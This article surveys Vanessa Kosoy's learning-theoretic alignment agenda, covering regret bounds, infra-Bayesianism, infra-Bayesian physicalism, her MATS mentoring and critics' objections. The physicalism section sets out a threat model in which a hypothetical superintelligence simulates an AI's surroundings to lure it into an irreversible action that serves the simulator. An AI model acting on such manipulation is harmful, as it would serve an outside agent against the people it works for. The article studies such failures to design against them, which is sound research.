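# Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda for AI alignment and its SERI MATS scholars

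## What the agenda sets out to prove, and how it came to SERI MATS

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a research programme in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their users actually have. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, a researcher could specify an AI design, state assumptions about the world and the user, and prove that the AI pursues the user's goals under those assumptions. Most of the tools come from learning theory, the part of mathematics and computer science that studies how much data and computing time a learner needs to perform well.

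Vanessa Kosoy, who created the agenda, has a bachelor's degree in mathematics. She told the interviewer Will Petillo that she worked in software for many years, mostly in computer vision, before her research began to receive funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI alignment. According to her MATS profile, *Vanessa Kosoy*, she now leads research at the group CORAL, directs AI research at the association ALTER and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel.

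Kosoy uses "agent" to mean a system that has goals, learns a sophisticated model of the world around it and uses that model to make long-term plans. This includes humans and would include aliens. She wants the definition to be this broad partly because an AI that learns human values has to model humans, so the mathematics must cover them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her fullest statement of the programme, adds that the danger and the remedy both involve agents. She fears a catastrophe caused by an AI that plans well towards a wrong goal, and the protection she has in mind is an AI that plans well towards a right one.

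### AIXI and its five problems

Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which combines three ingredients.

An agent starts out ignorant of its environment and learns from what it observes. In Bayesian probability theory, the agent gives each hypothesis about its environment a starting weight, called a prior, then raises or lowers that weight according to how well the hypothesis predicted the observations.

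The starting weights favor simple hypotheses. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. If a lever has paid out on each of fifty pulls, "it always pays" and "it pays until the hundredth pull" fit the record equally well. But if the second takes ten more bits to write as a program, AIXI gives it about a thousandth of the weight.

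Finally, the agent maximises expected utility. For each possible course of action, or policy, it averages the reward over all the programs by weight, then follows the policy with the highest average. In symbols, AIXI follows the policy π that maximises the sum over all programs q of 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(π, q), where ℓ(q) is the length of q and V(π, q) is the total reward that π earns if q runs the environment. A policy may react to everything the agent has seen so far, so the formula already accounts for learning.

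AIXI is ideal only in the sense of being powerful. Kosoy told Petillo that it would be extremely unsafe unless someone gave it the right utility function, which is itself a hard problem. Its use to her is as a clean definition with visible gaps, and she finds five:

1. Limited computation: no computer can run AIXI, because some of its hypotheses are programs that never halt and no general procedure can tell which, whereas a real agent must choose with limited time and memory.
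2. Guarantees for the actual environment: AIXI does best on average over all computable environments, which leaves open how well it does in the one environment it happens to be in.
3. Values about unobserved things: AIXI's utility depends only on what it observes, while a person can care about the number of people who have malaria without ever seeing them.
4. Cartesian privilege: AIXI counts a hypothesis as simple if it gives a short description of the agent's own inputs and outputs, whereas a physicist counts a theory as simple if the equations for its particles or fields are short.
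5. Describing real agents: the definition starts from a chosen utility function and asks what an ideal agent would do, so it offers no way to look at a person or a trained network and work out whether it is an agent and what it wants.

Kosoy deliberately leaves expected utility off the list. Theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's derive it from a few assumptions about consistent preferences, and critics usually attack one of those assumptions. She treats the theorems as evidence rather than conclusive proof, and puts more weight on how much successful theory rests on expected utility, from control theory to game theory. This is a reasonable way to choose a starting point, but it does not settle whether a human being has anything close enough to a utility function for an AI to infer, and much of the agenda depends on the answer.

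### The case for a theory

Kosoy begins by arguing that experiments on today's AI systems cannot, on their own, show how future systems will behave. Applying a result to a larger model, a new architecture or an unfamiliar domain requires a reason to think the same pattern will continue, and a trend line does not provide one. Behaviour may change abruptly beyond the range of the data, or developers may switch to a different kind of algorithm. In her interview with Petillo, Kosoy compared the situation with climate science. Climate scientists have not yet seen the worst warming either, but they have physics to explain why carbon dioxide heats the planet and roughly how far the effect extends. She said AI researchers are like someone who has the correlation but not the physics. They cannot fill that gap by trial and error if the first serious error kills everyone.

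Kosoy wants both experiments and theory, and thinks that theory has fallen behind in alignment. The premise does not establish that a theory must consist of theorems about ideal agents. A rougher theory, of the kind engineers often use, might extrapolate well enough.

Her next premise is that proofs make a safety argument more reliable. Suppose that the argument for a design's safety has ten informal steps, each independently 95 percent likely to be sound. The whole argument then has only about a 60 percent chance of holding, and some steps may hide assumptions that nobody has noticed. A proof removes the doubt about the steps and leaves only doubt about the assumptions, which are written down where other people can attack them. Kosoy takes cryptography as her model. Cryptographers typically prove that anyone who breaks a protocol could also solve some mathematical problem, and they conjecture,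 on strong evidence, that the problem is too hard to solve. She would accept something similar in alignment, with proofs where possible and precise, well-supported conjectures elsewhere.

She also thinks a theory of agents would improve informal reasoning about AI, even where it doesn't yield a proof. Similarly, people who know what "heat", "work" and "entropy" mean reason better about engines even when they calculate nothing.

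The agenda's boldest premise explains why so much of the work addresses questions that seem remote from safety. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that if nobody understands some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and an AI that has it without anyone knowing how or why is probably unaligned. Alignment is a small target, and designers are likely to miss it if they do not account for a large effect.

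The argument depends mostly on the second half of this dilemma, which is open to doubt. Engineers have often built things that worked before anyone could explain them. Kosoy replies that capability and alignment differ in this respect. Enough blind search tends to produce capable agents, as evolution did, because capability is useful in almost any environment. Nothing similar pushes an agent towards human values, which are complicated and shaped by accidents of one species' history. She accepts that training on human data helps. But an AI strong enough to defend against other AIs would have to act in situations far outside that data, and she sees no good reason to trust that its values would hold there. Readers who expect learned values to generalise well will therefore find the dilemma less convincing.

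The agenda rests on the assumption that intelligence has a compact mathematical theory. Kosoy's evidence is that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet the same brains turned out to be able to write code and design rockets. That hints at some general property that makes an agent effective across many environments. But a large stock of separate tricks, each useful over a fairly wide range of tasks, could also explain why humans do well in new settings, and a theory of such a collection might not be compact.

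### Objections and replies

A theorem applies only to systems that satisfy its assumptions, and real systems may not. Kosoy grants this, and gives the example that a provably secure protocol doesn't help someone who uses their birthday as a password. She expects engineers to check every assumption against the actual implementation, with help from physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. The comparison with cryptography makes alignment's assumptions look somewhat easier to check than they are. Cryptographers' conjectures concern exactly defined computational problems, and they have spent decades trying to refute them. An assumption about how people reason is harder to state exactly, and it is not obvious how to refute it.

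The gap is especially wide for deep learning, since nobody has a full mathematical account of why it works. Kosoy described several ways around this to Petillo. Someone may develop such an account, which could then be combined with her theory of agents. Researchers may instead use her theory to invent new algorithms that they understand. If neither works, they could design practical systems by analogy with simple ones that have proofs, much as deep Q-learning, a method for training game-playing networks, follows an older algorithm that mathematicians understand well. The last route is the easiest to imagine but gives the weakest guarantee, because the analogy adds another informal step.

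Timing is the objection that Kosoy takes most seriously. In a 2023 article she wrote that she was fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution, but that it was "much harder to say whether the solution will arrive in time", with most of the work still ahead. MIRI had by then turned from mathematical research to influencing policy, because its leaders thought too little time remained for theory. Kosoy disagreed. She argued that a successful policy to delay dangerous AI would only provide time, which somebody would still have to use. Shortly after the article, she also estimated that AI capable of threatening humanity was still multiple decades away. AI has since advanced fast enough to make that estimate look much too long. Her argument about policy doesn't depend on the estimate, but it does require that policy actually delay dangerous AI.

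Marcus Ogren, who discloses that he is married to Kosoy, argues in a review posted under the LessWrong copy of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that a partial result might still be useful. He thinks other researchers can learn of pitfalls they had not considered from an unfinished theory and use its components in designs that lack a full proof. He considers this outcome worse than a provably aligned AI but far more likely.

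Another reader objected in the same discussion that safety research in the setting of AIXI is overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating research. If AI systems will soon do most alignment work, a small group of human theorists may matter little. A different reviewer asked who is thinking about what those automated researchers should do, and suggested that Kosoy's open problems might be a large part of the answer. In a separate post, Kosoy classed delegating alignment research to AI as one "alignment strategy" and value learning as another. The reviewer's suggestion seems right, since automated researchers need well-posed questions and a proof is easier to check than an informal argument for safety. But it supports writing the problems down clearly more than it supports spending years of human effort on solving them.

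### From the 2018 essay to the 2023 restatement

Kosoy first set out the agenda in 2018, in an essay that proved no new theorems. The essay already took AIXI as its starting point. AIXI's faults, she wrote, included standing outside the world it reasons about and being unable to represent an environment as complex as itself. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which describes the universe without giving the agent a special place in it, followed in 2021. In April 2022 she explained it to a wider audience on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). That year she also used it as the basis for PreDCA, a proposal for an AI that infers its user's goals and acts on them. A summary and a short critique of the proposal had appeared on LessWrong by November 2022.

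The 2023 article brought these pieces together and renamed PreDCA as Physicalist Superimitation. Kosoy says she wrote it partly because readers kept mistaking the whole agenda for infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning with sets of probability distributions, which is only one part of it. She also wanted to recruit researchers. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme does little to speed it up. Kosoy replied that hers had many well-defined problems that researchers could work on in parallel, but too few researchers.

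### Kosoy as a MATS mentor

Some of the people who worked on the agenda came from MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. It was earlier called SERI MATS because it began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Its organisers thought alignment had no agreed paradigm and wanted to back many different agendas, so that a single mistake would not make them all fail.

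The surviving documents suggest that Kosoy first mentored in the winter 2022 cohort. In April 2022, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Z, 2022) announced a summer cohort with six mentors: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. MATS now counts seven mentors for that summer, from organisations that include MIRI, but does not name them. The seventh was probably William Saunders of OpenAI rather than Kosoy, since MATS's *Dane Sherburn* lists him as the mentor of a 2022 scholar. This is not certain, because the profile places Sherburn in an "Autumn 2022" cohort but carries the standard text about the summer one. Hubinger worked at MIRI at the time, so its inclusion does not point to Kosoy. No known document describes a summer stream under her name.

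Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022) announced the winter cohort in October in *SERI MATS Program*, which lists Kosoy among its seventeen mentors. She later pointed applicants to work by her scholars from that cohort. Scholars first trained online for six weeks, at 10 to 20 hours a week. Mentors then selected scholars to do full-time research in Berkeley from 3 January to 24 February 2023, with a possible two-month extension. These scholars met their mentor for an hour or two each week. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered $6,000 for completing the training and $16,000 for completing the research phase.

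Kosoy is not in the mentor list for the following summer in *SERI MATS* (2023). She returned for the winter of 2023–24, but joined too late to be included in the original announcement. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that this cohort had 63 scholars. The programme accepted 15 percent of its 429 applicants, and the rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent. Kosoy also gave her scholars a lecture course on the agenda, and in October 2024 she posted the recordings online as *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*.

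Her stream asked for more mathematics than most newcomers to alignment have. The description in MATS's *Agent Foundations* calls for people who have proved difficult original theorems, can make a vague idea rigorous and can navigate the earlier literature on their own. It also asks for a background in the theory of computation, probability, general topology and functional analysis, and experience writing in a crisp academic style. Applicants also had to solve a set of mathematical problems. Scholars got a weekly one-hour group call, a shared Slack workspace where Kosoy usually answered within a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts. The same page directs applicants to a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism.

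In February 2025 Kosoy proposed a summer programme of her own for two to four people, in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*. She had in mind mainly doctoral students and postdocs in mathematics or computer science. She cancelled it for lack of funding and referred interested readers to the PIBBSS fellowship, another research programme for newcomers to alignment, where she invited applications to work with her in January 2026.

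## Regret bounds, and learning when no hypothesis is true

AIXI has no guarantee for the particular environment it acts in. Learning theorists usually want a guarantee for every environment a learner might face. They state it in terms of regret, the reward an agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start.

### Regret bounds

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines. In each round an agent pulls one of several arms and receives a random reward, whose distribution depends only on the arm. Let V*(e) be the average reward of the best arm in environment e. The regret of a policy π over T rounds is then

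Reg(π, e, T) = T · V*(e) − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r_t is the reward in round t and E stands for the expected value. In more complicated environments, the first term becomes the expected total reward of the best policy for e. A regret bound is a function f such that

Reg(π, e, T) ≤ f(T) for every environment e in the hypothesis class,

that is, in the set of environments the learner considers possible. The bound is useful if f(T) grows more slowly than T, because the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero.

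Kosoy's (2024) master's thesis at the Hebrew University, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, starts from a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB takes each arm's average reward so far, adds a bonus that shrinks as the arm gets more pulls, and pulls the arm with the highest total. The agent then either earns well or gets data that helps correct an overly optimistic estimate. With k arms and rewards between −1 and 1, the regret over T rounds is at most 8√(kT ln T) + 3k. For ten arms, the bound is about 0.094 per round over a million rounds and 0.011 per round over a hundred million.

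A regret bound that holds in every environment is a much stronger guarantee than good average performance. An agent that considers a thousand environments equally likely can fail completely in one of them with little effect on its average. More generally, if the average regret over a prior is B, the regret in an environment with prior weight w could be as high as B/w. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under AIXI's prior, so a bound on the average guarantees nothing there within any realistic lifetime.

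*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also uses regret bounds to define learning. An agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact, so a bound shows what an agent can learn and how much data it needs. This matters for alignment because an AI meant to learn human values must get enough information to do so in a practical amount of time.

### Traps and passwords

A trap is an irreversible transition into a state from which the agent can never recover the lost reward. Suppose an agent must open one of two doors, A or B, on its first move. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per round forever, and the other leads to a room that gives no reward forever. If the agent opens door A with probability p, its regret over T rounds is (1 − p)T when A is the good door and pT when B is. For any p, at least one of these is T/2 or more. The agent can't use experience to avoid this regret,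 because it learns which door is good only by making a choice it can't undo.

Since AIXI's hypothesis class contains both environments, AIXI satisfies no regret bound over that class. Learning theorists usually rule out traps by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails in the real world, where an agent can fall off a cliff and other agents remember what has happened to them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that if we give up on regret bounds and aim for the best average performance instead, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard when traps are possible, so there is almost certainly no efficient general algorithm for it.

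Some environments without traps still take an extremely long time to learn. Suppose a terminal unlocks when the agent enters the right 20-bit password, one bit per step, and clears the entry after a wrong one. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step while the terminal is unlocked and 0 otherwise, and it can lock the terminal again at any time. An agent that tries the 1,048,576 possible passwords in turn needs about 524,000 tries on average, or more than ten million steps, compared with 20 steps for an agent that already knows the password.

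Yet the environment is simple by the usual measures. Its description consists of a few rules and the 20 bits of the password, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in about forty steps. It would be natural to hope for a regret bound of the form

C · K^a · D^b · T^c,

where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it), D is the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, and C, a, b and c are constants with c below 1. The hope has some basis, since Russo and Van Roy had shown that regret in a bandit setting grows with the square root of the amount of information the agent has to learn.

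This bound fails as passwords get longer. Lengthening the password from 20 bits to 40 adds about 20 bits to K and 40 steps to D, but it raises the expected number of tries to about 550 billion. No fixed powers of K and D grow that fast. For most of the search the agent earns nothing, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

Kosoy blames both problems on the usual definition of a guarantee, not on the agent. This seems right, since no agent could know in advance which door is safe or what the password is. A better definition would have to require less of the agent without becoming trivial.

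### When the hypothesis class leaves out the world

A regret bound covers only the environments in the hypothesis class, and a real agent's environment is almost never one of them. The agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each one must be simple enough for it to simulate, at least roughly, but the world contains the agent itself and much more. Learning theorists call this nonrealizability. A larger prior does not completely solve the problem. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that "no-free-lunch" theorems prevent a learner from treating every environment as possible.

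The difficulty is especially severe when two agents try to learn about each other. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Kosoy and Pathak describe a related difficulty, the "grain of truth" problem, in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). Suppose Alice and Bob each assume the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob faces an opponent he had ruled out. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a partial solution using "reflective oracles", idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. But it works only if all the agents use the same oracle, so somebody has to coordinate their designs.

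Low regret on every hypothesis in the class does not guarantee low regret in environments outside it. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) shows this with a deliberately foolish policy. The agent has a good action, which loses no reward, and a bad one, which loses 1. It sees a 0 or a 1 after each move, and its hypothesis class contains only bandits, in which the observations do not depend on earlier rounds. The policy takes the bad action for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switches to the good action forever. In a bandit with random observations, the alternation soon breaks, so the policy loses only about two rounds' worth of reward. But if the observations always alternate, which no hypothesis in the class allows for, the policy takes the bad action forever.

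Matolcsi concedes that the example is contrived and that training might never produce such an agent, but a proof cannot assume that it won't. If the hypothesis class is enlarged to include alternating worlds, the same problem arises with some other regular pattern that the larger class leaves out.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with nonrealizability. It lets a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. A person can learn that hot stoves burn without modeling the rest of the kitchen, and an agent should be able to do the same.

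In the bandit version, a hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to each action x. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, which means that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. The actual distribution may change from round to round, even in response to the agent's earlier actions, as long as it stays in the set. A hypothesis can therefore be true of an environment far too complicated for the agent to simulate.

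The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in its credal set:

v_h(x) = the minimum, over all P in h(x), of the expected reward under P.

If the agent knew that h was true, it would choose the action x with the highest v_h(x). This is the maximin rule, and the highest value, V_h, is the average reward that h guarantees.

Economists used the maximin rule long before Kosoy, partly to account for the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People typically value a $100 bet on red from the known urn above the same bet on the unknown urn, and likewise for black. No single probability of red in the unknown urn explains both preferences, because the values of its red and black bets would have to add up to $100, so they couldn't both be below $50. If the credal set allows any probability of red from 0.4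 to 0.6, then under the maximin rule both bets on the unknown urn are worth $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret by comparing the agent's reward with this guaranteed value. For a true hypothesis h, it is

T · V_h − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

taken for the worst environment that h allows.

Suppose that, under the true hypothesis, arm A pays 0.5 on average and arm B may pay anything from 0.4 to 0.9. The maximin rule picks A, because B guarantees only 0.4. An agent that always pulls A has zero regret by this measure, even if B would have paid 0.9 in every round and earned it 400 more over a thousand rounds.

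This is less of a concession if the hypothesis class is rich, because more than one hypothesis can be true at once. If the class also contains the true hypothesis that B pays between 0.8 and 0.9, then always pulling A has a regret of 0.3 per round. As Appel and Kosoy note, an agent with low regret for every hypothesis in the class must earn at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. It can miss an opportunity only if no hypothesis in the class guarantees that opportunity.

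Regret can also be measured against the best fixed action in hindsight, as researchers often do when an environment can behave adversarially. Tian and colleagues constructed environments with several steps per episode in which this regret must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Kosoy accepts a weaker comparison so that she can assume less about the environment.

### Three steps towards usable bounds

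Kosoy proved the first bounds in 2024, for problems where the credal sets depend roughly linearly on an unknown parameter. In one of her examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The average number of trips on one road is constant, and so is the average total of trips to the beach and the cinema, but the split between beach and cinema changes with the weather, the films and the lights. Ordinary bandit theory doesn't apply because the distribution of traffic is not fixed. Theories of adversarial bandits allow it to change, but with infinitely many possible timings they require the reward to vary regularly with the timing, which it may not do if drivers change their behaviour abruptly. Kosoy's algorithm, a relative of UCB, only has to learn the two constants. Its regret over T rounds grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

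In 2025, Appel and Kosoy replaced this special case with a general theory. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. Roughly, it measures how much regret an agent may have to accept while learning little about which hypothesis is true. The agent has low regret if it predicts well and this coefficient is small.

The algorithm makes its predictions by running a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits whenever the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. The algorithm sets the odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant. No bettor can then keep winning, so the prediction errors stay limited. Another, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. With n hypotheses, the total error relative to a true one is at most ln(2n/δ), with probability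 at least 1 − δ. Doubling n adds only ln 2 to this bound.

The theory determines which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow as T raised to a power below 1, if good enough predictions are possible. It is less exact about the power. In one type of case, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2).

Appel and Kosoy also covered reinforcement learning in episodes, where actions affect what happens later in the same episode. With S states, A actions, episodes of length H and T episodes, their regret bound is about H√(S³AT). This grows more slowly with T than the earlier bound by Tian and colleagues, which grew as T^(2/3), but it depends more heavily on the number of states. Ignoring constants and putting rewards on the same scale, the new bound is better only after about S⁷A episodes, or 50 million for ten states and five actions. This setting also rules out traps, because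 every episode starts afresh.

Neither result guaranteed that the algorithm runs in a reasonable amount of time. Kosoy and Pathak provided such a guarantee in October 2026 for a special case in which the possible actions form a ball, the possible outcomes form another, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The solutions to these equations must also reach some minimum depth inside the ball of outcomes, because the bound gets worse as that depth shrinks.

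The algorithm uses an ellipsoid to record the combinations of actions and outcomes it has seen. It picks an action by an optimistic score and repeats it until the outcomes depart far enough from the record, then expands the ellipsoid and picks again. Each expansion adds so much to the ellipsoid that only about log T expansions are needed over T rounds. Regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better than √T. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a weaker bound of T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the bound over a million rounds from about 10,000 to 1,000.

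Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Finding the best action is then hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. The simplex is a very natural case, so the restriction to balls is a serious one. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed an example where finding the best action is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. Efficient algorithms for richer settings will therefore need further assumptions, and nobody yet knows which would be both sufficient and realistic.

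### What Matolcsi objected to

Matolcsi came to Kosoy's SERI MATS stream from pure mathematics. Towards the end of his three and a half months there, he wrote a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, published in February 2023. He found definitions, theory-building and conjectures, but very few proved properties that infra-Bayesian agents have and AIXI lacks. He had expected so much formalism to solve a large part of the problems it addressed. He didn't think this reflected badly on Kosoy, since the problems were hard and only two people had worked on them for a few years. He advised newcomers to attempt their own theory first.

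In his technical article, Matolcsi called the existing performance guarantees "pretty weak", but he also gave an example of what credal sets add. Consider a sequence with a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any larger square) and a 0 everywhere else. A learner whose hypotheses are all finite-state machines has no exact model of this sequence, so it may behave foolishly. An infra-Bayesian learner can use the partial hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0. Low regret under this hypothesis rules out the foolish behaviour, because an adversary bound by the rule could produce the square-free sequence to exploit it.

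The theorems since 2023 address part of the complaint about results by giving rates of learning and, in one case, an efficient algorithm. They do not yet cover an agent whose actions have lasting consequences in a world as complex as ours.

Matolcsi's other main objection is to worst-case choice. An agent might learn that hot stoves burn and assume the worst about everything else. If something unexpectedly good then happens, the agent can meet its guarantee without avoiding the stove. Suppose its best hypothesis guarantees 0.5 per round if it stays away from the stove, and touching the stove costs 0.3. If good luck raises its reward to 0.9, it can burn its hand in every round and still earn 0.6. Its regret is then negative, so this behavior violates no regret bound.

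A hypothesis that guaranteed more of the good luck would solve the problem. One suggestion is to add hypotheses such as "the stove burns, and everything else costs at most c on average". Matolcsi replies that the average must be taken over some period, and no fixed period works if the good and bad streaks keep getting longer. Averaging over the agent's whole life would make the hypothesis depend on the length of that life, and the agent could then need half its life to test it.

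Elsewhere, Kosoy has rejected the idea that infra-Bayesian agents simply expect the worst. They assume the worst within each hypothesis, but they have a prior over many hypotheses and learn which ones hold. One hypothesis might put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds, and an agent that learned this could plan accordingly. In her words, the agents assume the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable". This answers the charge of general paranoia but does not fully answer the stove example, which depends on good luck that no hypothesis in the class guarantees. How serious that is depends on whether a manageable class can cover most of the regularities an agent will meet, which the theorems do not settle.

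A reader of the review raised a different doubt about how much the framework adds, citing Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a predictor fills a box with money only if it predicts that the agent will take that box and leave a smaller, certain prize. Infra-Bayesian treatments had assigned infinite reward to cases where the predictor is wrong, so that a worst-case calculation would ignore them. The reader thought that this merely put the desired answer in by hand. Kosoy replied that newer versions of the theory do not need the infinite rewards, and that the important question is what an agent can learn. An ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games of this type, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it unless the outcome depends on what the agent would do after seeing something that never happens. She acknowledged that this is a standard for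 agents to meet and not yet a concrete algorithm.

Matolcsi agreed that the theory handles Newcomb-like problems well, but he doubted that ideal agents matter. He expects the first AI systems that could defeat humanity to be about as capable as Napoleon and Edward Teller combined, and also able to copy themselves. He argued that a better theory of ideal agents would not have helped Napoleon's teacher raise a peaceful citizen, and he expects such AI systems to be similarly messy. This is a prediction about which systems people will build, so Kosoy's theorems cannot settle it. Matolcsi was more interested in the questions behind infra-Bayesian physicalism, but he considered that framework a failure because its monotonicity principle prevents an agent from counting the running of any computation as bad in itself.

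## The agent as part of the world, and how it could learn a user's values

Regret bounds treat an agent and its environment as two separate things that exchange actions and observations. Kosoy calls this the Cartesian framework. A real AI runs on hardware inside the world it reasons about, and ignoring this can badly distort the AI's beliefs.

### A world built around the agent

A Cartesian agent predicts its own observations, so the laws of physics alone are not a complete hypothesis for it. The hypothesis must also include what Kosoy calls bridge rules, which locate the agent in the universe and translate particles or fields into observations, such as the pixels of its camera. These rules are long, and AIXI's prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit.

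On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of a towel thrown over the agent's camera. "All the pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of pixels, so the agent takes seriously the hypothesis that physics works normally until the pixels go black, and then some constant of nature changes. A physicist would dismiss this at once because, in terms of particles, a dark camera image is a complicated event with no special significance.

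The same bias could make an AI believe it lives in a simulation. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) describes an AI called Kappa in our universe and a superintelligent agent called Mu in a hypothetical one. Mu wants to influence our universe, so it simulates Kappa's surroundings and makes the simulated observations easy to locate. Suppose the bridge rules take 300 bits for our universe and 100 for Mu's, and the two hypotheses are otherwise equally long. Kappa then gives the simulation 2²⁰⁰ times as much weight as reality. Kappa can't correct this from its observations, because the simulation matches reality until a moment Mu chooses. Kappa then takes the action that would be best if it were in the simulation, which in our universe is irreversible and favours Mu.

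This can happen even if Mu does not exist, as long as Kappa can reason about other possible universes well enough to work out what an agent like Mu would want. The attack is therefore a worry about very capable AI. Kosoy credits the scenario to Paul Christiano, and it led her to add Cartesian privilege to her list of problems.

### Hypotheses about the universe and its computations

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) removes the agent's point of view from its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a pair (Φ, Θ), where Φ is a set of possible physical states of the universe and Θ is a joint belief about the physical state and the results of computations, represented as a generalised credal set. The agent can be unsure about computations because it hasn't run them all, so Θ may allow for a world in which 7 × 9 is 42.

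A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the universe runs. The idea is that the universe runs a computation if its physical state depends on the result. In Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), 7 × 9 counts as running if anything in the universe depends on the answer. Someone entering it into a working calculator or arranging 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid would be enough.

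For a program with two possible outputs, the transform gives a simple bound:

P(the universe does not run the program) ≤ 1 − d,

where d is the total variation distance between the physical predictions for the two outputs, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 0, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 1. Then d is 0.7, so the chance that the program isn't running is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, it would provide no evidence that the program runs.

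Credal sets are essential here. With ordinary probability distributions, the transform concludes that more or less every program is always running.

An IBP agent knows its own source code. It searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code runs and expects to see the inputs the code receives there. It needs no separate bridge rules, so Mu's universe loses its large advantage in simplicity. Kosoy and Appel accept that simulation attacks remain possible, but the false hypothesis is no longer overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. The agent can also learn from its own existence. A theory that explains how the agent came about, such as evolution, gains influence over its choices, and the agent can ignore universes that don't contain it.

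The framework also lets an agent care about things it never observes, because it assigns value to computations rather than observations. An agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules, can value any part of the universe that runs a grid containing them. An agent that wants diamonds can define them in some theory of physics and check whether the universe runs the computations that theory describes. Kosoy and Appel suggest that much the same could work for human values, most of which concern people and social interactions. The framework also allows two agents with different sensors to have exactly the same utility function, which is hard even to define for Cartesian agents.

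This requires accepting IBP's philosophical view that a person is a computation, whatever hardware runs it. IBP also does not count copies, so running exactly the same experience twice is no better or worse than running it once. Gergely Szűcs has since applied IBP to quantum mechanics in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*.

### The monotonicity principle

The original bridge transform can show that a computation is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal more. Together with worst-case choice, this leads to the monotonicity principle that Matolcsi objected to, under which an agent cannot count an additional computation running as bad in itself.

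Kosoy illustrated the principle with an agent that cares only about the experience of being in a red room and the experience of being in a green room. Let L be its loss, with R and G for the experiences that occur. The principle requires

L(neither) ≥ L(R) ≥ L(R and G) and L(neither) ≥ L(G) ≥ L(R and G).

The agent can therefore never prefer that one of the experiences not happen. If it cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome. If it cares about the world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it values. Most people disagree, since they would prefer that a life of constant torture never happen.

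In an example from *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a child will get an ice cream if the agent creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years. Suppose the torture adds 1,000 to the agent's loss, the ice cream subtracts 1, and repeating the same torture adds nothing. The agent cannot rule out that exactly this torture is already happening somewhere, perhaps inside quarks. It therefore chooses to torture the person, because its worst-case loss is 999 if it does and 1,000 if it doesn't.

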